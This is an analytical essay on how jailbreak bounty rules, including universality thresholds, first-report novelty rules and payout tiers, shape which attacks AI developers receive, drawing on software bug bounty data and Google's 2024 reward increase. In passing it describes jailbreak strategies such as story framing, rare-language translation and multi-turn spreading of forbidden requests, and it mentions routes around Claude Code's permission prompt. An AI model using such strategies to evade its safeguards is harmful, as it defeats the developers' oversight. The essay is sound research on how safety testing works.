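# How bounty rules for novel jailbreaks decide which attacks AI developers see

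## Jailbreak bounties and the steps between an attack and a report

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for detailed help making a chemical weapon, and some add separate filters that cut off such help if the model starts to give it. A jailbreak is an input or strategy that gets the model to help anyway. Since at least 2024, AI developers have paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and report them privately. These payments work like bug bounties, the standing offers that software companies have made for many years to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules.

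Bounty rules set which targets are eligible, what counts as a success, who may take part, how much a finding earns and when the finder may talk about it. These rules also affect what the developer learns, because outsiders tend to look for attacks that earn a bounty, and the developer sees only the attacks that someone found, chose to report and got past the program's checks. The attack distribution (the relative frequency of different kinds of attack) in these reports can differ greatly from the one in real misuse.

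### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks range from those that unlock a single mildly improper answer to those that give access to a whole field of dangerous knowledge. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works across most or all of a set of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains why developers worry about this kind most. It argues that a non-expert trying to carry out a long scientific process needs reliable answers, because they cannot check them, and needs help with the vast majority of the stages. The answers also have to be specific and detailed, because general knowledge is not enough. A jailbreak that works on only one question leaves the non-expert stuck at the next stage, whereas a universal jailbreak in effect removes the model's safeguards.

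Testers set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a strategy that got the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the follow-up, used eight questions and a similar 50% threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Leaving aside differences in grading, a strategy that worked on eight out of ten questions would be universal on the leaderboard but not in Anthropic's ten-question test. The difference matters financially to bounty hunters because Anthropic scaled its payments by the number of questions broken.

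### From published rules to payment

The case for borrowing bounties from software security is that outsiders will find flaws whether or not anyone pays them, and a finder with nowhere to report a flaw may publish or sell it. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether existing bounties could be extended to AI, whether AI companies should offer their own, and whether governments or philanthropists could pay where a company would not. They also asked what would count as a patch for an AI system.

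Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made a firmer proposal. It recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems, on the grounds that people outside a company had "too little incentive, and no formal process" for reporting them. It also cautioned that a badly specified bounty could create perverse incentives, that the community of hunters might be too small to give strong assurance, and that the analogy with software bugs was imperfect. By August 2024, Anthropic was offering up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in high-risk areas against a safety system it had not yet released.

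The 2018 question about patches matters because jailbreaks are usually handled differently from ordinary software bugs. Once engineers fix the faulty code behind a bug, they no longer need the report. Developers usually respond to a jailbreak by training a filter to recognise that attack and others like it. The report becomes training data, so it matters what other examples the developer has.

Many bounty programs run on HackerOne, a company that hosts them for other organisations, and HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* describes the usual process. The finder submits a report and gets an automatic receipt. The report then goes through triage, a check for validity, severity and duplication that typically takes two to four business days. The affected company takes another four to ten days to confirm the impact. Payment follows about two weeks after submission, engineers work on a fix, and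 the finder may ask the company for permission to publish the report. To qualify for payment, a report must fall within the program's scope and describe something reproducible and previously unknown.

Reports affect a finder's reputation as well as their earnings. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a finder gains seven reputation points for a report that leads to a fix, loses five for one with no valid reproducible issue, and loses ten for spam. A duplicate, which is a valid report of a flaw someone has already reported, normally earns no money, but it earns two points if the original led to a fix.

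The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 for flaws in its infrastructure and code are an example of typical bounty rules. The company pays only for the first report of a flaw, and only if its staff can fully reproduce it. Several flaws with the same cause earn one bounty. Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days and to take no legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

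### Four chances, multiplied

Take an attack family to be a group of attacks that share a basic approach. For an attack from that family to reach a developer through a bounty, someone has to search for attacks of that kind, find this one, report it, and have the report accepted. Write the chances of these four steps as *s*, *f*, *r* and *a*, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance that the attack reaches the developer is then the product:

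*P* = *s* × *f* × *r* × *a*

A family's expected share of accepted reports is its share of real misuse times its *P*, divided by the sum of that product over all families.

Christey and Martin (2013), who had maintained two large catalogues of software flaws, applied similar reasoning to software security in *Buying Into the Bias*. They traced the steps from a researcher picking a program to examine, through discovery and the decision whether to disclose, to a catalogue entry, and argued that bias enters at every step. In August 2008, a single researcher using a crude but effective method caused a marked spike in one type of flaw. Only *s* and *f* had changed, but a reader of the totals might have inferred that this type was becoming more common. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping his findings private to give his new business an advantage.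 This lowered *r*, which would reduce the number of catalogue entries without making any control system safer.

Each bounty rule mainly affects one of the four chances. The size of the reward and the choice of target affect the chance that someone searches for a given attack. OpenAI (2026) describes periodic private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk. A campaign like this draws effort towards biology and presumably away from whatever the same people would otherwise have attacked.

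Whether someone finds an attack depends on how hard the attack is, which no rule can change, and on the skill, time and access of the people looking, which entry conditions can change. Skill may matter a lot. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had many universal jailbreaks, and an expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many of them as a random search did. A program that admits only experienced attackers will therefore turn up different attacks from one that is open to anyone.

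Whether someone who finds a jailbreak reports it depends on what they could get by selling, publishing, using or keeping it instead. A higher payout and a promise not to sue make reporting more attractive, while a strict secrecy clause deters people who want to publish. Penalties can also discourage reporting, since someone whose attack works only occasionally may decide that reporting it isn't worth the risk of losing five reputation points.

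During triage, the program decides whether to accept a report. It checks that the finding does not fall under a scope exclusion (a class of finding it will not reward), that the attack can be reproduced, and that it meets the program's threshold for universality. If the program has a novelty rule, it pays only for attacks the developer does not already know about.

Assigning each rule to one step is a simplification, because hunters read the rules before they start. If a program refuses to pay for a class of attack, few people will spend much time on it, so a rule about *a* also lowers *s*. This effect may not appear in the program's records, because the developer receives few submissions of that kind and so rejects few.

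This example uses invented numbers to show how quickly the chances compound. Attack families A and B are equally common in real misuse and equally hard to find.

| Step | Family A | Family B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone searches for it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 times |
| The searcher finds it | 0.1 | 0.1 | equal |
| The finder reports it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| The program accepts the report | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 times |
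| Product | 0.0648 | 0.0030 | 21.6 times |

Out of every 1,000 attacks in each family, about 65 from A and 3 from B become accepted reports. Family A therefore makes up about 96% of accepted reports, or 0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.0030), although it accounts for only half of the misuse. None of the individual gaps is extreme, and closing one of them would not change much. If the program accepted reports of B as readily as reports of A, A would still supply 88% of what the developer sees.

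A developer that knew all four chances could correct for them by giving each report of B 21.6 times the weight of a report of A. But it can measure only the last chance from its own triage records, because the first three depend on people it mostly cannot observe. If any of the four is zero for an attack, the developer receives no reports of that attack to reweight.

### What developers do with the reports

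The skew matters because developers train on the reports, or at least on the techniques they reveal. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen conversations and block content on listed dangerous subjects. To produce training data for them, Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it generate new attacks. Those descriptions cannot include a family of attacks that nobody has reported or published.

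How much this matters depends on how well a classifier generalises. Classifiers can catch attacks they weren't trained on. In automated tests, the guarded system of Sharma and colleagues refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But a held-out test can contain only attacks that somebody thought to include, so it doesn't show how well the filter would handle a family of attacks missing from both the training and test data.

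Training against a reported attack can also increase false alarms. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to both until July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, described the episode as a ban over a jailbreak. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the technique, which Amazon had reported, in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Users will tolerate only so many false alarms, and a developer that trains against every attack it hears about uses up that tolerance on the ones that happen to get reported.

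Developers also use reports to decide what to repair first. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last measure. But a novelty rule pays nothing for an attack the developer already knows, so researchers can have little incentive to report a well-known jailbreak that still works, even when it is among the more urgent to fix.

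Anthropic lists a bug bounty among the measures by which it meets its own safeguard standard for more dangerous models, and Sharma and colleagues presented the absence of any universal jailbreak after more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) as evidence of robustness. The invented families show that the strength of such evidence depends on how likely an attack is to be reported. Suppose 100 attacks of each family are in circulation, and each has an independent chance of leading to an accepted report. The chance that the developer receives no accepted report is about 0.1% for family A and 74% for family B. An absence of reports is therefore strong evidence that family A is not in circulation, but very weak evidence about family B. It would be even weaker in reality, because the chances are not independent and all 100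 attacks go unreported if nobody looks for family B.

This may have happened with Claude Fable 5. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with specialist testers, developed a jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two days it had extended the approach to multi-step actions, though it did not get the model to complete a long malicious task. The institute used different methods from the bounty and warned against treating its time and effort as a measure of relative robustness, but the bounty's result still depended on who was testing and how.

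### The worst attack or the usual mix

A developer may well not want its reports to resemble real misuse, although the discussion so far assumes that it does. Common attacks leave traces in a company's own traffic, and Anthropic, for one, runs classifiers over past conversations to identify likely jailbreaks. A bounty is arguably most useful for finding attacks that have not yet appeared there and would do great harm if they did. For that purpose, a sample tilted heavily towards rare and severe attacks is desirable.

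Statistically, one reproduced jailbreak also provides far more evidence about rare catastrophic harms than another long run of refusals. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the evidence from a clean test, meaning one with no failures, with that from a single observed failure when the aim is to distinguish a given rate of harmful output from half that rate. With 520 test prompts and a harm rate of 1%, the clean test provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as the failure. The two provide equal evidence at a rate of roughly 0.13%, and at one in 100,000 the failure provides about 266 times as much as the clean test.

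A bounty can thus serve two purposes, finding the worst attack and estimating the mix of attacks, and rules that suit one can undermine the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in red teaming generally, which testers traditionally used to discover what kinds of weakness a system had and now increasingly use to produce success rates for comparing systems. The paper argues that a success rate is meaningful only relative to a stated distribution of attackers' goals and a stated set of conditions. A bounty's records include neither unless the developer reconstructs them.

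The verdict on the invented example depends on the developer's purpose. If family A contains the severe attacks, a developer looking for the worst case can be satisfied with the 96% figure, and errs only if it treats that figure as representative of actual misuse. If family B contains the severe attacks, the same rules fail the developer both in finding the worst case and in understanding misuse.

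## Paying only for the first report of an attack

Most bug bounties pay for each flaw once. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic writes, "we only award the first report that was received", and "Multiple vulnerabilities caused by one underlying issue will be awarded one bounty." Those rules don't cover jailbreaks, but offers for "novel" jailbreaks, such as Anthropic's in 2024, work on the same principle.

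Paying only for the first report suits ordinary software better than it suits jailbreaks. Once engineers have fixed a software bug, a second report adds almost nothing. But the filters that developers train against jailbreaks still let some through, so a second report may show that a fix has not held. Repeat reports also give some idea of how common an attack is, but under a novelty rule developers don't pay for either kind of information.

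### Crowds and duplicates in software bounties

The best evidence on how finders behave under first-report rules comes from software. For *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected the date and size of every reward in 35 public programs on HackerOne, from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then fell roughly as *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a program's tenth week yields about 40% as many rewarded bugs as its first, and its hundredth week about 16%. Some programs departed from the pattern; Twitter's rate of discovery, for example, stayed almost constant.

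Maillart and colleagues then asked whether a researcher gains financially by staying with one program. Let *k* be the number of rewarded bugs a researcher has found there. Total reward grew as *k*^1.40, but the frequency with which researchers reached *k* bugs fell as *k*^−1.85, so the expected payoff, the product of the two, fell as *k*^−0.45. Going from one bug to ten multiplies the reward by about 25 and the chance by about 0.014, which cuts the expected payoff to roughly 35% of its starting value. For a researcher who spreads the work over all programs, the exponents are 1.24 and −1.05, so the expected payoff rises as *k*^0.19, or by about 55% over the same range.

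Researchers can therefore earn more by moving to another program, and they did move. In the simplest version of the paper's regression, each additional program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Maillart and colleagues favour the explanation that each researcher has particular skills and habits of mind, finds the bugs that suit them, and then stops finding more. They advise programs to recruit new people rather than work harder at keeping those who have already done well.

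I think the data leave room for another explanation, because they include only reports that earned a reward.

A researcher who found ten real bugs but was second to report nine of them appears in the paper's data as having found one. Some of the falling return may therefore come from the first-report rule, and the paper cannot separate this effect from that of researchers running out of ideas.

Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022), in *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*, had access to duplicate reports because Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, gave them its full records, including those of invitation-only programs. They compared March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021. The number of active security researchers rose by 72% in the 2020 period, when pandemic lockdowns had left many security workers with time to spare.

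| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 9,525 | 25,864 | 10,195 |
| First reports of a flaw | 3,444 | 4,232 | 3,821 |
| First reports as a share of valid ones | 36% | 16% | 37% |

Valid reports rose by 172% in 2020, while the number of distinct flaws rose by 23%, about the same rate as the year before. In public programs, the extra effort was almost entirely redundant: researchers submitted 12,012 more valid reports (up from 5,417 to 17,429) but found only 36 more distinct flaws (up from 1,109 to 1,145). Private programs received about 4,300 more reports and gained about 750 more flaws, but the number of active private programs had also nearly doubled, which gave researchers new programs to search.

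This seems to conflict with another result from Maillart and colleagues, who found that a program with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many rewarded bugs. But they compared different programs, and a program with more bugs to find probably attracts more researchers. The pandemic is closer to an experiment because it added researchers much faster than targets, and it mostly produced duplicate reports.

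The fall from 36% to 16% overstates the damage to researchers' earnings, because the figures include programs that award only reputation points. In programs that pay money, the first-report share fell by 30%, compared with 55% overall. Newcomers did worst. Across all of 2020, people who had joined that year were first on only 7% of their valid reports, compared with 48% for those who had joined in 2017. Veterans may have learned where others do not look, but people who are rarely first also tend to leave, and between 71% and 76% of each year's recruits had gone by the following year.

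Zrahia and colleagues regard much of this duplication as a missed opportunity. They estimate that the platform could have found more than twice as many distinct flaws in 2020 if the number of programs had grown at the same rate as the number of researchers. The estimate holds only if software has a practically endless supply of flaws.

The same figures are more encouraging about what a developer gets to see. About 84% of the valid reports in spring 2020 were repeats, and Bugcrowd still has them on record. Researchers sent them in because they did not know that someone else had already reported the same bug, and because Bugcrowd gives points for valid duplicates. So a novelty rule mainly stops the repeats that finders can predict, and these are easiest to predict when the attack is famous.

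### When two jailbreaks count as one

Software bounty platforms decide whether two reports are duplicates by comparing the fixes they need. Intigriti, another bounty platform, tells companies to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. Under Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, a finding that needs a separate fix earns a separate reward, even if it closely resembles an earlier one.

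In one example from HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, a finder reports four flaws of the same type on one administrative page of a large application. Each needs a change to a different line of code, so the company should pay for all four. In another example, seven such flaws turn up in a small application where most of the inputs have the same weakness. That problem is systemic, so the company should pay in full for the first three reports and add a single discretionary bonus for the rest.

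A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a specific line of code, and whether the fix for one attack also stops another depends on how well the retrained filter generalises.

One finder might get forbidden answers by setting the request inside a story. A second rewords the story, which looks like a duplicate. A third translates it into a language that is rare in the filter's training data, so the retrained filter may miss it even though the strategy is the same. A fourth keeps the story but spreads the request over a long conversation, and a fifth drops the story and keeps only the long conversation. Each attack closely resembles the one before, but the first and last share no technique. A program that treats every close resemblance as a duplicate would pay only for the first of the five, while one that treats any difference as new would pay for rewordings.

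A developer could turn the same-fix test into an experiment by training its model against the first attack and measuring how often the second still works. If the second attack's success rate fell from 80% to 15%, someone would still have to decide whether that made it a duplicate, and the size of the drop would depend partly on how many training examples the developer generated. Whether the two reports earn one bounty or two could also depend on which came first, because training against a broad strategy may block a narrow version of it, while training against the narrow version may leave the broad one working.

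Existing software bounty rules conflict on whether a way around a fix earns a new bounty. HackerOne treats a way around a completed fix as a new flaw. In one of its examples, a company blocks an attack with a filter but leaves the faulty code in place. Someone then gets a differently written attack past the filter, and the company owes a second, identical bounty. HackerOne adds that the company should invest in repairing the code. A jailbreak classifier is a similar filter, but the developer has no simple way to repair the underlying model. Under HackerOne's rule, every rewording that gets past the retrained classifier would earn the full bounty.

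Read literally, Anthropic's one-cause clause could lead to the other extreme, where Anthropic owes one bounty for all jailbreaks. In a sense they all have the same underlying cause, which is that training does not make a model refuse reliably. Nobody would run a jailbreak program with a single bounty, but the words "underlying issue" do not specify how broadly to define a shared cause.

Anthropic already interprets "duplicate" broadly in one software case. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission to run commands, and Anthropic is working on a single repair for the various ways around that prompt. It still welcomes reports of such flaws but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the planned repair would cover them. The first person to report a particular route could therefore still have the report closed as a duplicate.

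### How finders respond to the rule

A finder's expected earnings from an attack are roughly the chance of finding it, times the chance that nobody has reported it yet, times the reward. Common attacks are easy to find but have probably already been reported, so the rule encourages finders to look for unusual ones.

Some code-auditing contests create a milder form of the same pressure by splitting payment among everyone who reports a flaw. Under Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, a lone finder of a severe flaw gets 10 points, two finders get 4.5 each, and three get 2.7 each. Code4rena's *Awarding* discounts shared findings more steeply. In its sample calculation, the only person to find one severe flaw gets about $4,799 of a $5,000 pot, while the 19 people who reported another severe flaw share the remaining $201.

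This incentive to find unusual attacks is useful if a developer wants to hear about rare and catastrophic ones. But an attack can be unusual without being dangerous. A novelty rule pays for attacks that differ from those the developer already knows about, and severity affects the payment only if the developer includes it in the price list.

The developer hears about each common attack once. For example, if four families of attack make up all misuse and finders discover all four, the program pays for one report of each.

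| Attack family | Share of misuse | Paid reports | Share of paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | 1 | 25% |
| X | 30% | 1 | 25% |
| Y | 9% | 1 | 25% |
| Z | 1% | 1 | 25% |

The paid reports list the kinds of attack that exist, but not how often each is used. A developer that treats them as a measure of frequency will misjudge its defences. A filter that stops half of W and all of the other families blocks 87.5% of attacks weighted by paid reports, but only 70% of real misuse. A filter that misses all of Z and stops everything else blocks 75% of attacks weighted by paid reports, but 99% of real misuse.

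How the program decides which reports have the "same cause" can skew the mix of paid reports further. If it merges every rewording of W into one report but accepts five versions of Z as separate strategies, Z accounts for 62.5% of the paid reports but 1% of the misuse.

The developer may also never hear about a common attack, because everyone who finds it may assume that someone else has already reported something so obvious, and so have reason not to write it up.

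The rule also doesn't pay anyone to check whether an old attack still works, though a two-year-old jailbreak that works is as useful as a new one to someone who wants a forbidden answer. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models bounties as a race in which researchers and attackers look for the same flaws and the company pays only for the first valid report. The model assumes that the company notices and patches a flaw once an attacker has exploited it, so a flaw has value only to whoever finds it first. This assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks because people can use them quietly and repeatedly.

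This drawback of the rule is probably the easiest to reduce, because the developer has the original report and can rerun the attack on every new model. But it cannot rerun the modifications that attackers have made since. Outsiders are well placed to find those, and whether they get paid depends on how the program defines a duplicate.

Paying only for the first report also gives finders a reason to rush, since a rival may submit before them. Anthropic's requirement that staff can fully reproduce the flaw limits this, because a hasty report may not count as the first. Maillart and colleagues describe an older proposal by Andy Ozment to run the bounty as an auction, in which the reward starts low, rises steadily and goes to the first person to report. Finders would then weigh waiting for a higher reward against the risk that someone else reports first. The starting reward and the rate of increase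 are hard to set without knowing how many people are searching and how much their work overlaps.

Finders who expect payment per report also have a reason to split one discovery into several. Programs respond by merging reports, which can discard information. In a post on the forum of the software company Elastic, *Feedback on Duplicate Report Merging and Fair Bounty Consideration for High-Effort Findings*, a finder complained that the company had merged more than 55 reports into one. The finder accepted the need to consolidate but had tested many parts of the system by different methods. If a developer merged 55 variants of a jailbreak in the same way, it would record one attack, although the variants would be useful training examples and would help show how widely the strategy works. HackerOne suggests that software bounty programs pay a single bonus for a later report that maps all or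 many of the places a flaw affects.

Saving up variants is harder to prevent. Someone who reports three versions of an attack together may receive only one bounty, perhaps with a bonus. If a way around a fix counts as new, the same person can collect three bounties by reporting one version at a time and waiting for each fix before reporting the next. HackerOne forbids finders from stockpiling bypasses, but a company can hardly tell whether a finder discovered the second version last week or had it all along. The main deterrent is that somebody else may report it first. A developer that receives three such reports over six months may think its filter is failing against new attacks, when the finder had all three on the first day.

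Much of this behaviour depends on what finders can see. A finder usually cannot look up earlier reports, and Intigriti allows a company to mark a report as a duplicate of an issue it already knew about, so the finder has to trust the company. HackerOne adjusts its reputation points to what the finder could have known. A finder loses five points for a duplicate if the original was already public, but none if the company had fixed the original without publishing it.

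A developer has good reason to keep jailbreak reports secret, since publishing them would help attackers. Listing the known types of attack in general terms would save finders some wasted work, as Anthropic's notice about Claude Code presumably does. It would also stop the duplicate reports. Bugcrowd has thousands of duplicates from spring 2020 because the people who sent them didn't know what had already been reported.

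### Estimating what nobody has reported

Repeats have a further use, in estimating how much remains undiscovered. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It puts the chance that the next report will belong to a family not seen so far at

*families seen exactly once* / *all reports*

Suppose a developer has 40 reports. Ten families appear once each, and five families appear six times each. The estimate is 10/40, or 25%.

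If one of the 40 reports is picked at random and treated as the last to arrive, it reveals a new family only if its family does not appear among the other 39. That is true of ten reports. In general, if a report belongs to family *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of families seen once in *n* reports is the sum of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1) over all families. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1), which is the probability that a report belongs to a family absent from *n* − 1 others.

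Now suppose that the same finders make the same discoveries, but nobody submits a repeat because repeats earn nothing. The developer receives one report from each of 15 families, so the estimate becomes 15/15, or 100%. That figure is correct, since under these conditions the next report is certain to be new, but it is no longer evidence of how many attacks remain to be found.

The estimate is also distorted if finders withhold only some repeats. If they have a 20% chance of submitting each of the 25 repeats, the developer can expect about 20 reports, of which between 11 and 12 are the only one from their family. The estimate rises to about 58%, more than double the original 25%. A developer that did not know how many repeats were missing could not calculate the original figure.

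Even with every repeat report recorded, the estimate still applies to the attacks these finders would report next. It would apply to real misuse only if finders chose attacks the way malicious users do, and people seeking a bounty have little reason to do that.

### The case for paying once

The simplest argument for the first-report rule is that it saves money. In spring 2020, programs on Bugcrowd paid an average of $746 for the first report of each of 4,232 flaws, or about $3.2 million in total. Paying the same average for every valid report would have cost about $19.3 million without revealing any more flaws.

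The bill would probably have been even higher, because paying for repeats encourages people to submit copies. A jailbreak is often just text, and a developer that receives the same text from ten accounts cannot easily tell whether ten people discovered it independently or one person discovered it and shared it with nine friends. Copying happens even where repeats normally earn nothing. ITPro's *HackerOne employee fired for using position to steal bug bounties* describes an employee who used access to customers' vulnerability reports to sell those customers duplicate information.

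The sharing formulas are meant to pay for repeat reports without encouraging finders to submit the same finding from several accounts. Code4rena lists resistance to people with multiple accounts among the main goals of its design. The formulas work when a finder has no rivals. Under Cantina's scale, a lone finder who files a second report under another name gets a total of 9 points instead of 10. But a finder with one rival gets 4.5 points with one account and 5.4 with two, because the second account gives them two of the three shares. The same trick gains about 13% before bonuses on Code4rena's steeper scale, compared with 20% on Cantina's. A formula steep enough to remove the gain would leave later finders with very little, which is close to paying only the first.

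Duplicates also take time to check. Pearson and Russchen, in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, argue that each one adds to analysts' workload and delays work on new findings. They work for HackerOne and are promoting its duplicate-detection tool, so they have an interest in making the problem look large, but it is hard to dispute that duplicates slow analysts down.

Defenders of the rule can also argue that unpaid duplicates are still useful, because platforms log them and some encourage them with points. Intigriti's *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions* suggests that repeated reports can justify giving an issue higher priority. The Bugcrowd figures support this defence for flaws that finders do not know have already been reported. They support it much less for a jailbreak that has been on public forums for months, because a finder can guess that reporting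 it will earn nothing.

Penalising duplicate reports goes further than refusing to pay for them. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a game-theoretic paper in the journal *Management Science*, finds that a company can lose by penalising duplicate and invalid reports, even though its model assumes that such reports contain no useful information. The penalty makes finders spend more time checking their work and less time searching, which hurts a company that is poor at finding its own flaws, especially if duplicates are few or easy to process. In the model, better tools for sorting reports avoid this drawback and help the company as long as they are not too expensive. A developer that uses duplicates to judge how common an attack is, or whether a fix has held, has more to lose from a penalty than the company in the model.

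## Google's 2024 reward increase and the mix of bugs it received

Under a first-report rule, a finder's earnings depend on the program's price list. Large programs usually have payout tiers based on the target or the severity of the finding, and finders can read the list before they choose what to attack. If higher rewards attract them, a company that raises the reward for one kind of finding will get more reports of that kind, even if its products have not become less secure.

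In July 2024, Google raised rewards in the bug bounty for its main online services after leaving them almost unchanged since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's internal records to compare the bugs Google received before and after the increase. All the authors have Google affiliations, and one of them, Krzysztof Kotowicz, co-wrote the announcement of the increase. The paper nevertheless reports several results that weaken the case for the increase.

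### The new price list

Google sorts targets into tiers. Tier 0 covers its most sensitive services and flaws with global impact, Tier 2 its ordinary applications, and Tier 3 lower-priority ones, including some acquisitions. The top Tier 0 reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the top reward for the lowest-priority applications stayed at $5,000. An exceptionally good report could earn 1.5 times the listed amount. TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards* quotes Google's explanation that bugs were taking much longer to find as its systems became more secure.

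Rewards in Tier 2 rose as well. These are the maximum rewards for three kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Tier 0, before and after | Tier 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | $31,337 → $101,010 | $31,337 → $75,000 |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 → $75,000 | $13,337 → $50,000 |
| Running code on a user's device | $7,500 → $20,000 | $3,134 → $10,000 |

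Google had offered the same reward for the first two kinds in an ordinary application as in its most sensitive ones, so finders had no financial reason to attack the sensitive applications, which were presumably better defended. The new list pays more for the sensitive ones. Google had already paid 2.4 times as much in Tier 0 as in Tier 2 for code that runs on a user's device, and the new list lowered that ratio to 2.

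The data cover 957 bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024, with 18 months before the change and six from July 2024 onwards. Wang and colleagues merged duplicates and left out bugs from special grants and live events. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software.

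### More top-tier bugs, and perhaps more bugs overall

Google received about 13 more bugs a month after the change, an increase of a little over a third. The comparison programs received 11% more. To test whether the new rewards caused Google's increase, Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts from July onwards, then looked for a jump between the lines and a change in slope. The estimated jump was 13 bugs a month, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 29. The slope also rose, but both confidence intervals included zero. With only six months of data after the change, and bugs that can take months to find, these tests could easily miss a real effect.

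A more serious problem is that Google launched a separate program for its Cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards and its own publicity. Cloud products had accounted for roughly 40% of the original program's bugs. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs from both periods, the increase in the total disappeared. The Cloud launch may explain the increase, although a large grant in December also drew some of the best researchers away from the non-Cloud program.

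The evidence is much better for the top tier. Google received six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after it. The rate rose from one every three months to more than three a month. Both the jump and the change in slope were statistically significant, and the rise in Tier 0 bugs remained when Cloud bugs were excluded. Tier 0's share of all bugs grew from about 1% to about 7%, while Tier 2's share fell.

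Wang and colleagues found that "high merit" bugs, which Google's reviewers considered exceptional and often novel, rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month. Bugs of high or critical severity rose by 5.6 a month, but their share rose only from about 28% to 33%, which could be chance. The clearest change was therefore in the tier of the targets people examined, with much less sign that the typical flaw became more severe.

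Some of the growth may come from labelling. The old price list's top column was for applications that permit taking over a Google account, whereas the new one is for Tier 0 domains "or global impact". If reviewers applied the labels differently after July, they could have put more bugs in Tier 0 even if researchers' submissions hadn't changed. The bonus for exceptional reports may also have made reviewers more careful to mark them. Relabelling seems unlikely to explain a tenfold rise in the monthly rate, but with only 26 Tier 0 bugs in total, reclassifying a few would change the estimate a lot.

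Google also raised rewards in its mobile program by up to ten times in some categories in April 2024, and TechRadar's *Google increases Chrome bug bounty rewards up to $250,000* describes an increase for Chrome later that year. These higher rewards could have drawn researchers away from the main program or interested more of them in Google as a whole, so it is hard to say which way they bias the results.

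### How to read the elasticities

The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in reports received divided by the percentage change in reward. Wang and colleagues count distinct bugs instead of reports and use Google's average payment per bug as the reward. In Tier 0, bugs rose by 900%, from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, while the average payment rose by 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626. The elasticity is therefore about 7.2, so each 1% of extra pay went with roughly 7% more bugs.

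| Kind of bug | Extra bugs a month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The interval for Tier 0 is very wide because the calculation divides by a rate based on only six bugs. If researchers had found four bugs in the earlier period, the increase would have been 1,400% and the elasticity about 11, while nine bugs would have put the elasticity under 5. Wang and colleagues calculated their intervals by drawing bugs at random from the dataset 500 times and repeating the calculation, which accounts for this kind of chance variation but not for the effect of the Cloud launch or of any relabelling. The data support the claim that the number of top-tier bugs found responded more than proportionally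 to pay, but the estimate of 7.24 is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

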